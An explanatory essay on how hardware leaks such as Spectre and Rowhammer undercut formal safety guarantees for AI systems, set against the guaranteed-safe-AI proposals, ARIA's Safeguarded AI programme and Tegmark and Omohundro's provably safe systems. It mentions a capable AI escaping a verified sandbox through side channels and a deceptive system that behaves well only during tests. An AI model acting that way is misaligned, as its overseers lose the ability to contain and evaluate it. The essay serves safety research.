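# How leaky abstractions limit provable safety guarantees for AI systems

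## What a proof about a computer covers, and what happens beneath it

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. Some AI researchers want to apply it to AI systems, and to the sandboxes that isolate them from the rest of a machine, so that safety claims would rest on proof and not only on tests. Any such proof is about a mathematical model of the system, but the system runs on chips, which do things the model leaves out. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could flip bits in memory it had never written to, an effect now called Rowhammer. In 2018 others showed that ordinary processors could leak secret data through small differences in timing, an attack they named Spectre. Neither Rowhammer nor Spectre depends on a mistake in the software.

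### The layers of a computer

Engineers build computers in abstraction layers, each of which describes the machine in its own terms and hides how the layer below it works. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) describe these layers as a tower that rests on physics and rises from electrons through circuits and processors to programming languages. They are Google engineers with experience of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from web pages. Reading the tenth entry of a list is a small operation that shows what each layer hides.

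To read the tenth entry in a list, a programmer writes the list's name and the number ten. The language hides where in memory the list sits. Many languages also check that the list has at least ten entries and block the read if it does not. Checks like this keep one part of a program out of another part's data.

A compiler then translates the program into the instruction set, the documented list of operations that a processor offers to software. The read becomes an instruction to copy the contents of a numbered memory address into a register, one of a few storage slots inside the processor. The instruction set specifies the result of the operation but usually not how long it takes. *On the Spectre and Meltdown Processor Security Vulnerabilities* (Hill, Masters and colleagues, 2019) traces this convention to IBM's System/360 of 1964. Since then, the industry has considered a processor correct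 if its "timing-independent functional behavior" matches the instruction set. Leaving out timing is useful because the same program can run on both a cheap, slow chip and an expensive, fast one.

Beneath the instruction set is the microarchitecture, the hardware a particular chip uses to carry out instructions. Much of it exists to avoid waiting for main memory. A cache, for example, is a small, fast store that keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor. On an Intel Skylake chip, a read from the nearest cache takes about 0.25 nanoseconds and a read from main memory takes about 100, or 400 times as long, according to Hill's lecture slides (2019). The program receives the same value either way. The instruction set also describes a machine that finishes each instruction before it begins the next, but Skylake chips can have up to 224 instructions in progress at once, according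 to Hill and colleagues.

The circuit-level design, which engineers call RTL, describes those caches as registers and logic. It specifies which bits change at each clock tick and how the new bits depend on the old ones. It leaves out voltage, heat and the distance between wires, and treats every bit as exactly zero or one.

Main memory (DRAM) holds each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor, and a transistor connects that capacitor to a wire or cuts it off. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to restore it at regular intervals, an operation called refresh. These cells lie in rows of many thousands, and one wire, the wordline, opens a whole row at a time. None of this appears in the instruction set, where memory is a numbered sequence of places that keep whatever a program last put in them.

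### What a formal proof establishes

A formal proof about a computer is a conditional statement. It has the form

A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ ⇒ P

where P is the property of interest and the A's are assumptions. Some of the assumptions concern other software, such as the compiler. Those that concern the hardware or the physics beneath the system are its substrate assumptions.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls a machine and keeps its other programs separate. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's code always follows an abstract specification of its behaviour, to their knowledge the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. They state in the paper's opening summary that they assumed the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

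If an assumption is false on an actual machine, the theorem is still true as mathematics, but it does not establish whether P holds on that machine. Rechecking the proof will not reveal the false assumption. Someone has to measure the hardware or prove something about it from lower-level assumptions.

P may also be narrower than people suppose, even when every assumption holds. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes one such case. A separate proof establishes that the kernel stops secrets from passing between programs, but it covers only the channels in the hardware model, which omits timing channels. The developers consider this kind of limit normal for proofs about information flow, which "can never be absolute".

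Verifiers connect one layer to the next by refinement, a proof that a more abstract description allows everything that a detailed system can do. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes the kernel's correctness proof in these terms. The proof shows that the kernel's C code faithfully implements an abstract specification of how the kernel should behave, which includes not crashing. In principle, verifiers could stack such proofs from a program down to the circuits.

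Mcilroy and colleagues define correctness for the boundary between instruction set and microarchitecture. In their definition, σ is a state that a program can see, made up of the contents of the registers and memory and the current position in the program. A state of the real chip, μ, also includes the contents of caches and other hidden parts. A function R maps each observable chip state μ to the program-visible state σ that it represents. Every observable σ corresponds to at least one μ, and possibly many, because the same register and memory contents can occur with different cache contents. The chip is correct if, whenever the instruction set leads from σ to σ′, the chip has a path from some μ with R(μ) = σ to some μ′ with R(μ′) = σ′. Both machines are deterministic, so one such path is enough.

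The definition does not limit how many steps the chip takes to get from μ to μ′, or fix which of the many chip states behind σ′ it ends up in. Designers need this freedom, because without it no chip with a cache would count as a correct version of an instruction set that does not mention caches. But secrets can leak through the number of steps or the final chip state.

### Leaky abstractions

The programmer Joel Spolsky described the general problem in his essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (2002). An abstraction is leaky if the lower level it hides affects what happens above in ways the abstraction does not describe. Spolsky's example is driving in the rain. A car's roof, wipers, headlights and heater let the driver ignore the weather up to a point, but the driver still has to slow down because the road is slippery and visibility is poor.

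Spolsky's law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." Spolsky supported it with examples, not a derivation, so it is a rule of thumb about engineering and cannot show that any particular abstraction must fail. Several of the computing examples are about speed. A program can read a large table of numbers by rows or by columns and get the same result, but one order may be far slower because of how the underlying memory is organised. Spolsky saw such leaks as a burden on programmers, who still had to learn the lower level to fix the problems they caused.

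If the speed of a computation depends on secret data, an observer who times it can learn something about the data. This is a side channel, a way to learn secrets from effects such as timing or power use rather than from a system's intended outputs. Hill and colleagues recall a 1970s attack on an operating system called TENEX, which compared a password letter by letter and stopped at the first wrong one. An attacker who could detect how far the comparison had got could guess the password one letter at a time. The US Department of Defense raised concerns about side channels in its security criteria of 1983–85, and practical timing attacks on encryption date from at least 1996. Hill and colleagues write that many processor designers nevertheless considered side channels a modest concern at most until 2018.

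### Spectre

A fast processor's next step often depends on a value that has not yet arrived from main memory, and the wait can last several hundred clock cycles. In speculative execution, the processor uses that time to predict which way the program will go, save a copy of its registers, and run ahead along the predicted path. If the prediction is right, the processor keeps the results and has made use of the wait. If it is wrong, the processor discards the results, restores the saved registers, and continues down the correct path.

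When a processor discards work based on a wrong prediction, it restores the registers but not the cache. Suppose a program checks whether a requested entry lies within a list, and the processor predicts that it does. The processor may then read a secret value beyond the end of the list and use it in a second memory access, before the check fails and the processor discards the results. The second access has still loaded data into the cache, and which data it loaded depends on the secret value. An attacker who can influence the prediction and later time memory accesses can work out the value.

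*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, January 2018) reported this result. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, had independently done work that partly overlapped. Kocher's group confirmed the attack on several generations of Intel processors, on AMD's Ryzen chips, and on ARM processors from Samsung and Qualcomm used in popular mobile phones. They estimated that billions of devices contain vulnerable kinds of chip. In one demonstration, a program written in JavaScript, the language of web pages, read data belonging to the browser running it, which the browser's sandbox is meant to prevent.

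Meltdown, a related attack made public at the same time, exploited a delay between a forbidden read and the processor's response to it. This let ordinary programs read the memory of the operating system's kernel, at about 500 kilobytes a second (Walter, Athanasiou and Manolios, 2025, *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution*). Hill and colleagues listed twelve variants of the two attacks that were publicly known by October 2018. One of them worked over a network against a machine on which the attacker ran no code, though it extracted less than one bit a minute.

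Earlier timing attacks observed computations that a program actually performed, so a careful programmer could protect the few routines that handled keys and passwords. Spectre leaks the results of computations that never happened under the instruction set's rules, and it can reach data that no program is using at the time. Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that on existing hardware Spectre defeats all confidentiality that a programming language enforces, and they knew of no software fix that covered every variant. Chrome's developers stopped relying on the language to keep secrets from untrusted code and used separate operating-system processes instead.

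The guarantees that broke belonged to the upper layers. A language that checks the bounds of its lists is supposed to stop a program from learning what lies beyond the end of one, and an operating system is supposed to stop one program from reading another's memory. Both guarantees depended on the unwritten assumption that discarded work leaves no trace. The instruction set did not include this assumption, and the chips complied with it throughout, since the registers and memory always ended up as the documentation required. In terms of the definition above, a program can take in a secret bit and finish in the same visible state σ′ whether the bit was zero or one, while the chip finishes in one of two different hidden states that can be told apart with a clock. Walter and colleagues point out, however, that even the written specification of an instruction set is almost always informal, and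 that commercial processors generally come without a precise statement of what conformance means.

Experts describe the fault differently depending on the standard they apply. McIlroy and colleagues call the vulnerabilities fundamental design flaws rather than processor bugs, because they do not arise from errors in carrying out the design. Walter and colleagues call the optimisations "inherently buggy" and propose a stricter definition of correctness that vulnerable chips would fail. Hill and colleagues blame the definition of correct hardware itself, which they say has been inadequate since 1964. The computer scientist Andrew Myers made a similar point at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019). He said that before Spectre, people generally thought a layer was secure if its behaviour refined its specification, but the specifications had left out time. None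 of these experts found that a chip had violated its instruction set, so a flawless proof that a processor implements its instruction set would not have ruled out Spectre.

### Rowhammer

Rowhammer begins in the physical device. To read from a row of DRAM, the memory may have to open the row by raising the voltage on its wordline, and later close it again. If it does this enough times in quick succession, the changing voltage disturbs the adjacent rows, and some of their cells lose charge faster than they should. If a cell loses too much charge before its next refresh, its bit flips, even though the program never accessed that row.

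*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) gave the first thorough account of the problem. The researchers tested 129 memory modules from the three major manufacturers and produced errors in 110, including every module from 2012 and 2013. As many as one cell in 1,700 could flip. The researchers also caused errors on ordinary computers with Intel and AMD processors, using a program that had no special privileges and only read from memory.

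DRAM makers had known since the first commercial chip, the Intel 1103, that neighbouring cells can disturb one another, and they tested for it. As cells shrank, each held less charge and sat closer to the next, and faulty chips began to pass the tests. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2016), in *RowHammer*, date the earliest affected module to 2010 and estimate that a test that reveals every such error could take days or weeks. They knew that charge was escaping because some cells are full when they store a one and others are empty, and each kind failed only in the direction that a loss of charge would produce. How the wordline causes the loss is less certain. The 2014 paper offers three candidate mechanisms, which at least one major manufacturer confirmed as possible causes.

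Intel had filed patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012, so parts of the industry knew of the effect before the 2014 paper appeared. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, recalls that one conference rejected the work in 2013 and that two of the six reviewers at the next conference voted against it. The paper included a warning that an attacker might use the errors to take control of a machine, and Google's Project Zero did so in 2015. Newer memory is even more fragile. By 2020, some chips needed fewer than a tenth as many accesses to flip a bit as the chips in the original study, and researchers have repeatedly bypassed manufacturers' built-in defences.

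Here the hardware violated its written specification. DDR3, the type of memory in the study, is specified to hold a cell's charge for at least 64 milliseconds, the interval within which the memory refreshes every row, but disturbed cells lose their charge sooner. Kim and colleagues say this breaks two rules for the layers above: a read should change no data anywhere, and a write should change only the data at its own address. Software at every level relies on both rules, so a flipped bit can undermine a proof of almost anything, whereas Spectre threatens proofs of secrecy. Adjacent rows can belong to different programs, so one program can corrupt another's data without addressing it. The operating system's access checks don't prevent this, because the program makes only permitted reads.

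The effect also reaches the chips that run AI models. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a graphics processor common in workstations and also available from cloud providers. They tested five image-recognition models, and flipping a single bit in a model's stored numbers cut its accuracy by between 56 and 80 per cent. The card has error-correcting memory (ECC), which uses extra bits to detect some errors and repair some of those. The researchers assumed it was off, a setting that some cloud providers let their customers choose.

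In their 2016 summary, Kim and colleagues concluded from such results that nobody can guarantee strong isolation between pieces of software that share hardware without securing every level of the system. A proof that an AI system cannot leave its sandbox is a guarantee of isolation, so it can fail if a lower level is insecure. A proof about the AI model itself can fail too, because it assumes that the numbers in memory are the ones its developers put there.

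## The case for guarantees tied to a stated model of the world

Spectre broke security guarantees through an unwritten assumption about hardware, and Rowhammer broke them through a written one that turned out to be false. One response is to state such assumptions in every safety claim, so that people can examine them and check whether they still hold. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for AI. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and several specialists in formal verification. They use the name guaranteed safe AI, or GS AI, for a family of proposals that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the probability that it causes harm.

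Advocates of these guarantees start from the limits of testing. Testers spent several months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also predict behaviour only in conditions like those tested, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Advocates draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade when built in the 1870s. A deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

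### The three components

A guaranteed safe (GS) AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including its own hardware where that matters. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system meets the specification. That evidence can be a formal proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation.

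Definition 3.1 in the paper sets a condition for each part. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification "with respect to the world model". The world model should cover every potential future effect of the system and its environment relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects.

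A model over-approximates a system if it allows at least everything the system could really do. Suppose a chip takes either 4 or 400 clock cycles to read from memory. A model that allows any number from 1 to 500 is less precise, but a system that is safe for every number in that range is also safe on the real chip. Refinement works the same way, but a refinement proof connects two mathematical descriptions, whereas a world model has to cover a physical object, and showing that it does requires evidence from measurement.

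The authors also state the definition formally. Let S be the possible states of the world, A the actions open to the AI system, and O the observations it can receive. A policy π is the rule by which the system chooses actions, given what it has observed and done so far. The world model m, the specification ψ and the verifier V are then functions:

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]

V : Π × M → P([0, 1])

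Here Π is the set of all policies, M the set of all world models, Δ(X) the set of probability distributions over X, and P(X) the set of all subsets of X. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set contains one distribution if the modeller knows the odds, and many if nobody can say what the odds are, which is called Knightian uncertainty. The specification gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 in a given model, for example the probability that no harm occurs. The verifier calculates or narrows down that score, and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

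The specification and the verifier both take a policy and a model of the world, m, as inputs, rather than the physical world itself. A guarantee that a system causes harm with a probability of at most one in a million is therefore a statement about m, and applying it to the physical world assumes, among other things, that m is accurate. If m assumes that memory always keeps what a program last wrote, the guarantee does not cover a machine whose bits flip. If m allows up to a certain number of flips, the verifier has to show that the system stays safe despite them, and the guarantee covers Rowhammer attacks that cause no more than that number.

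Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a world model only as detailed as the specification and the system's operating environment require. For example, checking that a program never reveals a password requires a model of timing, which may be unnecessary for checking the program's final answer. They grade world models by how much safety each would provide, from black-box simulators, through models fully audited by human experts, to models derived from physics. One system can combine several grades, with a strict model of its engineered parts and a looser one of the people around it. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model list a set of things a person might do, and that the verifier check the specification against each.

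In 2024 the verifier looked like a serious obstacle. Proponents of these guarantees acknowledged that strong guarantees took a great deal of specialised labour even for simple properties of software, and they hoped that AI would take over much of the work. AI has since begun doing this work on a large scale. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents wrote over three million lines of machine-checked proof about the messaging app Signal. The proofs verify its core cryptographic protections down to the machine instructions in the instruction set, so they still depend on the processor and memory behaving as assumed.

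### What the guarantee assumes about hardware

Dalrymple and colleagues state their substrate assumptions in several places. The broadest, in Definition 3.1, is that the world model covers all relevant effects. For software, the world model includes a threat model, which lists what an attacker can see and do. In an example about translating code between programming languages, the world model consists of a threat model and constraints on the program's inputs. If the threat model leaves out the ability to measure time, a proof of secrecy based on it does not apply to an attacker who has that ability.

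In another example, an AI system allocates computing power in a data centre that runs programs for many customers. The specification requires it to be efficient, obey legal limits on computing, and protect against attempted breaches. The world model includes "tenant isolation" (tenants are the customers who share the machines) and "cryptographically secured hardware", and much of the security claim depends on these assumptions. Spectre and Rowhammer can both let one tenant's program reach another tenant's data, so the model assumes isolation that real chips have failed to provide. Cryptography can help establish which device is running and whether its software is genuine, but it does not stop charge from leaking out of a memory cell.

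The case for these guarantees also relies on runtime monitors, which watch a system in operation for signs that the world model is wrong. In one example, a self-driving car's monitors check whether road conditions still match the model's assumptions and, if they do not, trigger a backup action in advance. Hardware faults differ in how much they give a monitor to observe. Error-correcting memory can report some flipped bits, which may give warning of Rowhammer. But a monitor that compared the registers and memory with the model's predictions would find nothing wrong during a Spectre attack. It would have to watch the chip's hidden state instead, and even then some leaks could not be undone.

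When a monitor raises an alarm, the system needs a safe way to stop. Switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the proposal includes a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The backup has fewer safety rules to maintain, and its world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings, so it should remain reliable in more situations. The proposal would also limit how long an AI system is deployed, since a shorter period leaves less behaviour to verify. At the end of the period, the system would shut down or move to a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again.

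A backup adds less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the main system. In the standard calculation for two redundant components, if each fails at a rate of at most 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n², which is one in a million when n = 1,000. But if the controller and its backup share a vulnerable memory chip, a single fault may disable both, and the combined rate could be as high as one in a thousand. A designer who claims the one-in-a-million rate has to justify the assumption of independence, for example by using separate hardware of a different kind.

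### Whether a model can be complete enough

Critics can object that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough, even in principle. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier can take into account. They give a simple formula for how a small chance of model error at each step weakens the guarantee over time.

This reply works well for failures that somebody has thought to include. Engineers can put an estimated rate of memory errors into the model, or a range if they do not know the rate. A model covers an undiscovered effect only if it is permissive enough to allow the effect anyway. Designers who had never heard of Rowhammer could have covered it by assuming that any bit might change at any moment, but very little of what a program does can be proved safe under that assumption.

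Proponents also argue that if AI is powerful enough to be a serious danger, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI involve a system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could hardly do if the world were too chaotic to predict. This is a fair answer to the claim that such models cannot exist, but it does not show that defenders will have one in time. An attacker may also need to understand only a single flaw in a chip, whereas a guarantee has to hold against every such flaw.

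Their most persuasive reply is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. A company that relies on tests assumes that the machines it deploys will behave like the ones it tested, and a company that relies on human supervisors assumes that the supervisors' screens show what the system is doing. Building a world model makes such beliefs explicit. The authors add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure some property, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

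Written assumptions can be audited. In other safety-critical industries, a developer must list the premises behind a claim that its product meets the required level of risk, and a regulator can then challenge them. For example, an auditor could ask a hardware laboratory to test the premise that reading memory never changes it, and the 2014 Rowhammer study in effect tested that premise. An omission is harder to catch, as processor designers found with the instruction set, which does not specify timing.

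### Proof as one layer of defence

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have already compromised formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. One remedy they describe is to extend the proofs to the hardware itself. They also recommend defence in depth, which means protecting a system with several layers in case one fails, and they want developers to invest in cheaper methods such as testing alongside the more ambitious ones. They think partial successes such as verified sensors or a remote kill switch would be useful even if the full programme proved impossible. They concede that accurate world models, precise specifications and verification at scale are all difficult.

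By late 2025, some supporters of formal methods in AI security were making narrower claims about what proof can do. A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification fits the world. Even if the code has no mistakes, an attacker can exploit a badly chosen specification or a side channel that the model leaves out. These supporters see a proved component as one strong layer in a system that needs others, and think a sufficiently capable AI could probably still escape a formally verified sandbox through side channels. They have largely given up on proofs about large neural networks, which they think require too many resources, and concentrate on the ordinary software around them.

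This narrower aim is compatible with the GS AI definition, which does not depend on how developers built the AI system or whether anyone understands its inner workings. The verifier can check each output before it takes effect. For example, an AI system might be allowed to act only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a human-written specification. The neural network could then remain a black box, but the computer that checks the proofs and blocks all other actions would need to work correctly.

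### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest practical test of these ideas that public documents describe in detail. Dalrymple was its first director. It began in mid-2024 and will end in late 2027. The programme originally had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems trained to use them, and applications. Nine research teams joined the applications part to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI in safety-critical sectors, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

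The plan changed within months. ARIA had invited bids for a single £18 million grant to run the machine-learning part, with a deadline of 1 October 2025, but then cancelled the competition. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. ARIA redirected the money to the mathematical tools.

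The agency later dropped a planned second round of applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes such as those of a power grid. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page attributes this decision, too, to the pace of AI progress. The round was meant to help demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than open access through a chat service. It rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers falsified. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another of the 2024 paper's authors, took over as director. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a "gatekeeper", a verified checkpoint between powerful AI and the world, had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

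Much of the original mathematical work continues. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* pages list 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active, which all aim to define languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. One of the early application teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

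ARIA discusses hardware most fully in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its call for those cybersecurity projects. It argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage in "pure cyber", which it defines as operations carried out by sending bits through wires. It says the ways to attack a system in that domain are limited and can in principle be fully described. A footnote excludes physical side channels, supply-chain tampering and similar attacks, and leaves them to defence in depth. Rowhammer is hard to classify under this division because the attacker only runs a program but exploits a physical effect.

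ARIA is still concerned about side channels in the microarchitecture. The agency warns that attackers can operate in any layer below the verified one, and it wants to extend proofs from source code down to the instruction set and eventually to the circuit-level design. It does not consider this feasible with existing tools. Instruction sets are often defined only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and people discover the ambiguities when two chips behave differently. Some of the call's examples cover only much higher layers. For example, a proposed verified server for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, leaves the operating system, hardware and side channels out of scope.

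Another example is a proposed proof that an AI agent could use only the files, tools and network connections for which it holds explicit permission, even if an attacker took over the agent. ARIA suggests building on the seL4 kernel, so the proof would depend on seL4's assumptions about hardware.

Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to audit carefully. ARIA requires applicants to list the assumptions that remain outside their proofs, and it acknowledges that some may fail in use. It therefore planned to hire an independent team of attackers. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks producing and verifying a component, the attackers spend one week trying to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and choosing the next target.

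## The case for proofs that reach down to the physics

ARIA leaves tampering and physical side channels to other defences. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proofs should cover them too. Both later helped write the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They expect any such system to break into computers as well as the best human hackers do, and they argue that only a proof of safety can be relied on against it.

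### Checking proofs before acting

An AI's computations harm people only when they lead to actions in the world. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore place checks in the machines that carry out dangerous actions, such as DNA synthesisers, military drones and the graphics processors that run AI.

Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a formal proof that it will satisfy a given specification when run. George Necula proposed the idea in a 1998 thesis, and early applications covered basic properties, such as never treating one type of data as another. The recipient can check the proof without trusting whoever wrote the program. This suits an untrusted AI, which may write the program and the proof but not the checker, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, yet a checker for Metamath, a formal language for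 mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of code.

Provably compliant hardware is a physical device proved to meet a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and a graphics processor that runs only proof-carrying code.

A provable contract is secure hardware that checks a proposed action against a formal specification before allowing it. The name comes from smart contracts, programs that a blockchain executes automatically, but a provable contract controls a physical machine. A separate provable meta-contract would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

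In one scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and release it from drones. Under the proposal, the data centre's processors would not run an uncertified AI program, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. The attack would fail if any one of these checks worked.

Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify easily, so most of the deployed programs would be ordinary code. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and other AI tools would turn those algorithms into code with proofs.

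### The argument from impossibility

Tegmark and Omohundro's central claim is that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." Greater intelligence helps an attacker find flaws that testers missed, but it cannot produce an exception to a true theorem. A proven guarantee would therefore hold against attackers much more capable than its designers.

They also argue that a system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every mathematical structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, they conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a powerful AI may find a way to do so.

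The conclusion is correct for a digital machine that the axioms describe exactly. In principle, someone could list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either prove the property or contain a violation. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so the proof might be far too long to write down.

The argument is weaker for a physical chip. A proof may be missing only because the axioms describe the chip incompletely. The property could then hold on the real chip but fail on an imaginary one that satisfies the same axioms. A proof from axioms that are false of the chip is more dangerous, as Rowhammer showed.

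Tegmark and Omohundro say that a program could no more make compliant hardware run forbidden code than an engineer could break the laws of physics by building a perpetual-motion machine. This is true only if the device does what its specification requires, so they also want proofs about the device.

### Proofs about physical devices

Cryptographers define exactly what an adversary can do and prove that a scheme resists that adversary. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware designers to take the same approach, with formal models of the device, the adversary's abilities and the outcomes to prevent. They cite commercial secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that store secret keys, as existing work in this direction, but ask for proofs that go further.

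Their paper ends with a list of challenge problems, one of which is to build a framework for provably compliant hardware. They write that any physical system can be approximated as a classical or quantum computation, so the task is to bound the approximation error and work out what it means for the device's behaviour. For a memory cell, the approximation treats a varying amount of charge as a zero or a one. A useful bound would show that the charge never drifts far enough to be misread.

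Another challenge is to prove that a device detects tampering. The device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, along with a precise rule for when to warn other devices and erase its secret keys. Ideally, a proof would cover every physically possible attack. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an adversary with enough energy can destroy any device, so they aim to prevent the adversary from taking control of it. They also note that attackers can easily disable a device that shuts itself down when attacked, so they want networks of devices that keep working when some members fail. This would extend John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

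### When a model is a sound abstraction

A proof that starts from physics must get from charges and voltages to bits and programs without losing anything that matters. Dalrymple and colleagues call this kind of link a sound abstraction, which a footnote to their 2024 paper defines as a precise form of over-approximation: the model allows everything the real system can do, once that behaviour is described in the model's terms. The second most demanding grade on their scale of world models requires formal verification that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.

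Let X be the set of physical states and A the set of states in the model. The function f describes how the physical system changes in one step, and g describes how the model changes. Both can give probabilities for what happens next. The relation a links each physical state to the abstract states that represent it. The condition is

f ∘ a ⪯ a ∘ g

where each side reads from left to right. On the left, the real system takes a step and a translates the result into the model's terms. On the right, a translates the starting state and the model takes a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right side covers the left, so the model allows every result that the real system can produce.

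As a simplified example, suppose a memory cell holds up to four units of charge. At the start of a step it has 0, 1, 3 or 4 units. The model represents 3 or 4 units as a one and 0 or 1 unit as a zero, so each abstract state covers two physical states. During the step the cell loses one unit, if it has any. The memory then refreshes the cell, filling it if at least two units remain and emptying it otherwise. In the model, the bit stays the same.

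This model is sound. A cell that starts with 3 or 4 units of charge has at least 2 left at the refresh, so it ends full and still counts as a one. A cell that starts with 0 or 1 unit ends empty and still counts as a zero. Software can ignore the exact charge because all the physical states that represent a given bit lead to the same next bit.

If the condition holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps. Verifiers can also stack sound abstractions, just as they can stack refinement proofs, but a failure at one level would undermine every conclusion above it.

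### Why leaks break the condition

Rowhammer breaks the condition because activity in neighbouring rows makes the cell lose charge faster. Suppose the cell loses three units instead of one. If it starts full, it has one unit left at the refresh, so the memory empties it. The real step then ends in a zero, but the model allows only a one.

Spectre is less straightforward, because the registers and memory of a vulnerable chip always end up as the instruction set requires. The condition therefore holds if the abstract state contains only registers and memory. It fails when the abstract state also includes what an attacker can observe, such as the time on a clock. If a read takes 4 clock cycles in the model whatever the secret is, but 400 on the chip when the secret is a one, the chip produces a result that the model rules out.

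A model that allowed any time from 1 to 500 cycles would again cover the chip's behaviour, but it would not prove secrecy, because the actual time could still depend on the secret. Secrecy requires noninterference, the property that changing secret data never changes what an unauthorised observer sees. Proving noninterference requires a model that describes how the time depends on the secret, as well as the range of possible times.

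Berger and Naseredini (2026) show in *Mechanised operational semantics of Rowhammer* how a proof can repair a broken abstraction. The usual mathematical description of a program leaves out Rowhammer, but theirs gives each read or write a probability of flipping bits within a surrounding region. A variable can then lose its value without the program overwriting it, and the program can run a branch that the ordinary rules make unreachable.

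They then analyse a known defence, which places data far enough apart in memory that using one item cannot disturb another. They prove that under this arrangement the protected part of a program behaves exactly as it would without Rowhammer, however likely bit flips are inside the disturbed regions. The defence also preserves noninterference. The proof checker Lean has verified the whole argument.

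The theorem leaves out the physics of the memory chip, so someone has to establish separately how far a disturbance can reach. Berger and Naseredini describe the disturbance as negligible beyond a few rows. But Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Device-Level Physical Framework for DRAM Read Disturbance*, also study a related effect called ColumnDisturb. It travels along shared wiring and reaches distant rows, including some in neighbouring sections of the chip. They measured it in laboratory tests harsher than normal use. The theorem could still apply if the assumed region included all those rows, but the protected data would have to be much further apart.

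### Omohundro's reply on Rowhammer

In online discussions in 2024, Omohundro described engineering as a stack of models, each justified by the one below. He thinks today's chips usually keep their layers well separated, but an adversary can break that separation by acting on a layer below the digital one, as in Rowhammer attacks.

His preferred solution is to build memory chips that provably implement the digital model. Since many vulnerable chips are already in use, he also proposes a way to run programs on them safely. Researchers would build a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics and use it to identify every pattern of memory access that could flip a bit. AI tools would then translate programs into equivalent ones and prove that these never produce those patterns. He doubts that any other technique could deal with the problem.

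In the memory-cell example, Omohundro would restrict programs so that no cell ever loses too much charge, which would make the simple model of bits sound again. But an attacker would not volunteer to have a program translated, so the computer would have to reject any program without a proof that it avoids the dangerous patterns. Tegmark and Omohundro give this job to provably compliant hardware. The proofs would also have to account for all the programs that share the memory, since their accesses add up.

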